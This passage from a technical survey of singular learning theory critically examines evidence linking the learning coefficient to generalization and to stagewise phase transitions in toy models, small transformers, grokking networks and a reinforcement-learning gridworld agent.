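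The constant 96 also limits the theorem's practical use. With MB = 1 and λ = 100, the square-root term falls below 0.1 only with more than 184 million examples. The theorem is a step towards a result about ordinary trained networks, but it doesn't show that λ governs their error.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

The best-known evidence for a link in ordinary training comes from Lau and colleagues. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, a set of small labelled photographs, and varied one training setting at a time. Lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy were both associated with higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not explain the difference. When they repeated the learning rate and batch size experiments with momentum, the results were similar. Explicit L2 regularization,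 a penalty on large weights, was also associated with lower λ̂.

The experiment shows that λ̂ can distinguish networks that fit the training data equally well, and that lower λ̂ accompanies better generalization across these settings. It does not show that low λ̂ causes better generalization, because changing the learning rate also changes the curvature of the solution, the size of its weights and the function it computes, any of which could affect both λ̂ and accuracy. A stronger test would hold the training settings fixed and check whether λ̂ predicts accuracy across random starting points, and whether it does so better than measures of curvature.

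The experiment also does not test the formula λ/n, because it measures the test accuracy of one network, while the formula concerns the log loss of a posterior average. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, so even for a Bayesian predictor, a difference of 0.01 nats in expected loss would correspond to a difference of 500 in λ. The ResNet18 estimates are also meaningful only relative to one another.

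The correlation can also have the opposite sign. Urdshals and colleagues found that λ̂ rose smoothly during training in the larger Pythia models, while language models normally get better at predicting text as they train. This is consistent with the Bayesian theory, in which the expected loss near a solution w\* is about L(w\*) + λ/n, because a large fall in L(w\*) can outweigh a rise in λ/n. A network that ignores its input may have a very low λ̂ and still be useless. A low λ̂ is therefore a plausible sign of better generalization only when the networks being compared have similar losses, as most of the ResNet18 runs did on their training data.

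## Phase transitions: what needs a posterior and a sample size

The free energy depends on both loss and λ, and loss counts for more as the sample size grows. With few examples, a region with high loss and low λ can hold most of the posterior. As examples are added, the posterior mass moves to a region with lower loss and higher λ. This shift is called a Bayesian phase transition. Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in networks trained by SGD, whose loss sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly.

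### The critical sample size

Suppose that region A has a minimum loss L_A and a learning coefficient λ_A, while region B has a lower loss L_B and a higher coefficient λ_B. To leading order, their free energies are nL_A + λ_A log n and nL_B + λ_B log n. These are equal when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a λ gap of 5, the right-hand side is 500, which gives n ≈ 4,170. Region A holds more of the posterior below this critical sample size, and region B holds more above it.

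The change is fast but not instantaneous. The log odds in favour of B are 0.01n − 5 log n, so B's share of the combined mass rises from about 10% at 3,920 examples to about 90% at 4,420.

The formula leaves out the constant terms, which shift the threshold. If the constant c in the volume law is 1,000 times larger for region A than for region B, A's free energy falls by log 1,000, or about 6.9, relative to B's. The critical sample size then rises to about 4,940. A prior that puts very little mass near B has a similar effect.

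The threshold also depends on the particular sample, because the full formula contains empirical losses. If B contains the true distribution and A's best distribution is close to it, the loss difference on a single example has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Over 4,170 examples, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 9 nats, enough to move the threshold by about 1,000 examples in either direction.

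### Samples and training steps

In this formula, n is the number of independent examples, and no term measures training time. With 4,000 examples in the case above, region B has about 19% of the combined posterior mass whether the network trains for one epoch or a thousand, because the posterior depends on the dataset and not on the optimizer's progress. If SGD moves from A to B between the tenth epoch and the hundredth, a change in sample size can't explain the move.

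If every batch is new, one can set n to the number of examples seen, which is the step count times the batch size. SGD and the posterior can then be compared at the same n, but they are still different processes.

Discussions of phase transitions often combine three claims that need different support:

- The loss landscape contains regions with different losses and different values of λ. This claim is about geometry alone.
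- The estimate λ̂ changes during training when a network's structure or behaviour changes. This is an observation about training, and it needs no posterior beyond the localized density that the estimator samples.
- Learning moves from one region to another at a predicted point, or in a predicted order. This prediction needs either a posterior with a sample size or a separate theory of the dynamics.

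Predicting the right order is fairly weak evidence, because different theories often predict the same order. In the deep linear network described earlier, gradient flow learns a component of strength 1 before a component of strength 0.5. If each component added the same amount to λ, a Bayesian comparing models with and without each one would also adopt the stronger component first, because it removes more loss.

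Timing is more informative than direction or order. A component reduces the loss in proportion to its squared strength, so halving the strength multiplies the critical value of n/log n by four. In the earlier example, halving the strength less than doubles the time gradient flow takes to half learn the component, and that time also depends on the initial size of the weights. Measuring timing could therefore distinguish the two theories, but most studies of trained networks have tested only direction and order.

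### Polygons in a toy model

The clearest test of the critical sample size comes from Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their main example has six inputs, two hidden dimensions and 18 parameters. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and tries to reproduce its input, which has one nonzero feature at a time. The six columns of W can be drawn as arrows in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient of the loss vanishes, the tips of the longest arrows form a regular polygon.

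A pentagon represents five of the six features, and a hexagon represents all six. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more parameters, two in a column of W and one bias, which raises λ by 3/2. A third solution, the "5⁺-gon", is a pentagon in which the bias of the unrepresented feature is fixed at 1/12, the average value of that feature.

The table gives the exact λ and loss of each solution, and free energies calculated from the approximation that Chen and colleagues use. The free energies include a constant for the prior density at each solution but omit other constants.

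| Solution | λ | Loss | Free energy, n = 400 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 73.1 | 120.7 | 194.3 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 79.3 | 124.1 | 191.8 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 76.6 | 113.3 | 167.4 |

The formula predicts that the posterior switches between favouring the pentagon and favouring the hexagon at n = 601. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, using ten random datasets at each sample size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. This supports the predictive claim for a posterior. Without the prior constant, the formula would have given 445, so the constant matters even in this favourable case.

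The likelihood printed in the paper contains a factor of ½ that the loss in the formula omits. With that likelihood, the threshold would be about 1,320 examples, so the agreement holds only if the sampler used the loss without this factor.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near a four-sided solution and trained each for 4,500 epochs with batches of 20, or 225,000 steps. Fewer than ten showed a transition. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus in the loss matched the known solutions, and transitions to lower loss came with higher λ̂. The estimates were sometimes negative at very degenerate solutions, where they were more reliable for ranking solutions than as values of λ.

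These runs support the observational claim, but they also show how far SGD can depart from the posterior. SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the approximate formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at 1,000 examples. SGD sometimes moved from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, although the same formula gives odds of about 30 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at that size, and the 5⁺-gon becomes the more probable of the two only above about 1,590 examples. The 5⁺-gon doesn't hold most of the posterior at any sample size, because the hexagon has the same λ and a much lower loss.

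Chen and colleagues write that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. They propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when training moves from one region to another, the posterior also shifts between those two regions at some sample size. The move to the 5⁺-gon satisfies this hypothesis, even though the training set was smaller than the critical size.

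In an online comment, Murfet explains that, for large enough n, such an antecedent mainly requires λ to be higher in the new region. Proving this would be hard outside toy models, but one can estimate and compare λ in the two regions. The hypothesis therefore mainly predicts that λ rises when training lowers the loss, and it doesn't predict how many training steps the move takes. For two of the observed transitions, both between very degenerate solutions, the analysis was inconclusive because the supposed critical sample sizes were so small that the constants could determine the result.

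The theory also restricts the order of a series of transitions. If the constants are equal, the ratio of the increase in λ to the decrease in loss must grow with each successive transition. The series from a four-sided solution to the pentagon and then to the 5⁺-gon satisfies this condition, with ratios of about 56 and 216. But a process that makes the easiest large improvements first could produce the same pattern.

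### Stages in small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tested the observational claim in two transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text, and the other, with about 50,000, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input.

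They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed boundaries where it levelled off. This divided each run into five stages. They then looked for changes in what each network did and how it worked.

In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which words or word fragments tend to follow each other. By step 6,500, it had learned common longer sequences and had begun to use the position of each token in the text. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the fifth stage.

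The regression model first learned to predict zero, the best prediction it could make without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, until step 320,000, it got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its normalization layers went to zero. The fifth stage again had no clear interpretation.

Different random seeds gave similar stage divisions. In the regression model, Hessian-based statistics didn't show equally clear stage boundaries. This is good evidence that λ̂ can reveal changes during training, including some that are hard to see in the loss. Murfet told Filan that reading stages from the small bumps in the loss curve alone would have felt like "tea leaf reading".

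This evidence is limited, because Hoogland and colleagues searched many measures of structure and behaviour for changes that coincided with the stages. Networks change in many ways during training, so some of the matches could be due to chance. A stronger test would compare the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones, or fix the list of changes in advance. They also applied the estimator at checkpoints that may not have been minima, although its results were stable when the localization was strong enough.

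Some stages also don't follow the usual Bayesian pattern. The LLC fell while the language model was forming part of its induction circuit, and again during the two late stages of the regression model. At constant loss, the leading terms give the region with lower λ a lower free energy at every n above 1, so they give no critical sample size. Any delay has to come from the constants. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem.

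They use Bayesian transitions only as an analogy to motivate the stage boundaries. They don't predict at which step a stage begins or how long it lasts, and they leave the question of a causal link between degeneracy and structure to future work. In his 2024 conversation with Filan, Murfet said it was still unclear whether phases and phase transitions matter for very large models.

### Grokking at a fixed sample size

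In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. The sample size n does not change during this delay, so grokking cleanly separates training time from n.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies networks with squared activations that learn addition modulo a prime p. The paper explicitly does not equate sample size with training time. It uses λ to study which solution a posterior would favour, and treats when SGD reaches that solution as a question of dynamics.

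The paper's geometric claim rests partly on exact formulas. Let K be the number of hidden units. For a memorizing solution with a frozen first layer, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, provided that K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p². For a generic generalizing solution that uses all K units, in the range of widths the paper considers,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

These formulas do not show by themselves that the generalizing solution has the lower λ. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing solution has a λ between about 2,780 and 27,100, while the formula for the generalizing solution gives about 80,900. The paper allows for solutions that effectively use fewer units, but the generalizing solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 for its λ to fall below even the upper end of the memorizing range.

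The comparison is also uneven because the memorizing formula includes only second-layer weights. The exact results give reference values and predict that the final λ grows linearly with p and K, which the estimates confirm. But the claim that grokking moves a network from higher to lower λ depends mainly on measurements.

Those measurements support it. Across 100 training runs with p = 53, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy rose sharply, even though training accuracy stayed almost constant and the estimator used only training data. The trace of the Hessian also peaked before generalization and then fell, so during the transition itself λ̂ wasn't much more informative than curvature. Afterwards, λ̂ kept falling while the trace rose.

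The paper interprets the later fall as a simplification influenced by weight decay. The training results therefore test the observational claim. They are consistent with a preference for low λ but do not show that λ causes it. According to the paper, the connection between posterior concentration and SGD "remains open".

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict the length of the delay using the Arrhenius law from chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the change in free energy between the memorizing and generalizing networks.

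Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada reports that the change in free energy was related to the logarithm of the delay in the expected direction, but the fit had a low R². In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

The weak fit isn't surprising, because the difference in free energy between two regions doesn't determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating the barriers to future work. Without those estimates, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a better theory of the dynamics would predict the delay.

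### An agent looking for cheese

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The paper replaces the loss with the regret G(w), which is the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the agent with parameters w. Its generalized posterior is proportional to the prior times e^(−nG_n(w)), where G_n estimates the regret from n recorded episodes.

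They prove a free energy formula for this posterior and obtain a critical number of episodes n\*:

n\* / log n\* = (gap in λ) / (gap in regret)

The proof assumes that no possible episode has a higher return than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds, for example, in an environment without randomness when the model contains an optimal policy. At a local minimum that isn't globally optimal, the theorem also needs a version of the relatively finite variance condition, which one has to check separately. This requirement matters for the intermediate stages of learning, when the agent isn't globally optimal yet.

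The experiment puts a mouse and a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the rest. A convolutional network chooses the mouse's moves and learns by a standard policy-gradient method.

Training often passed through three phases. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability. It then went reliably to the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the average λ̂ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85.

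The rises in λ̂ coincided with sharp falls in regret, which supports the observational claim. Elliott and colleagues had predicted the direction of the change from the posterior. They chose this setting because it gave the highest proportion of runs with two transitions, so the averages do not show how common the three phases are. In some other settings, the network skipped the middle phase. λ̂ also fell gradually late in the last phase, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

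They also varied the discount factor, which determines how much a delayed reward is worth. When distant rewards had less weight, long routes reduced the return more, and networks left the first phase sooner. This agrees with the formula for n\*, in which a larger regret gap lowers the critical number of episodes. But a larger gap could also produce a stronger gradient and speed up learning without any posterior. Comparing the observed transition times with numerical values of n\* would be a more direct test.

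Elliott and colleagues suggest that their result may matter for AI safety, because a posterior can favour a simple policy with higher regret over the intended policy if the gap in λ is large enough for the amount of data. In their example, stopping training in the second phase would produce a mouse that heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. They call the precise relationship between SGD and their posterior an open challenge, so it is unclear whether SGD would stop there for the same reason.

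### Changing which solution training finds

An intervention can test the link more directly than watching λ̂ during training. *Patterning* does this with transformers that classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the original training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are correctly nested, and the other checks only that the number of opening brackets equals the number of closing brackets.

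Since both rules have the same loss, the leading terms of the free energy favour the one with lower λ. The experimenters estimated how each training example affected λ for each rule, then changed the training distribution to raise λ for the rule they wanted to avoid. Retraining with SGD shifted the proportion of networks that learned each rule. In a separate experiment, reweighting selected tokens sped up or delayed the formation of an induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter language model.

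These results are stronger evidence for the predictive claim than a correlation between λ̂ and behaviour, because an intervention chosen partly using the posterior theory changed what SGD learned. But changing the data also changes the gradients from the first step. The most influential examples in the bracket task were sequences that were almost nested or had almost equal counts, and these could steer training for reasons unrelated to λ. The paper calls the assumption that SGD finds solutions favoured by the posterior "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". A useful control would change the early gradients by a similar amount while leaving the difference in λ between the two rules unchanged.
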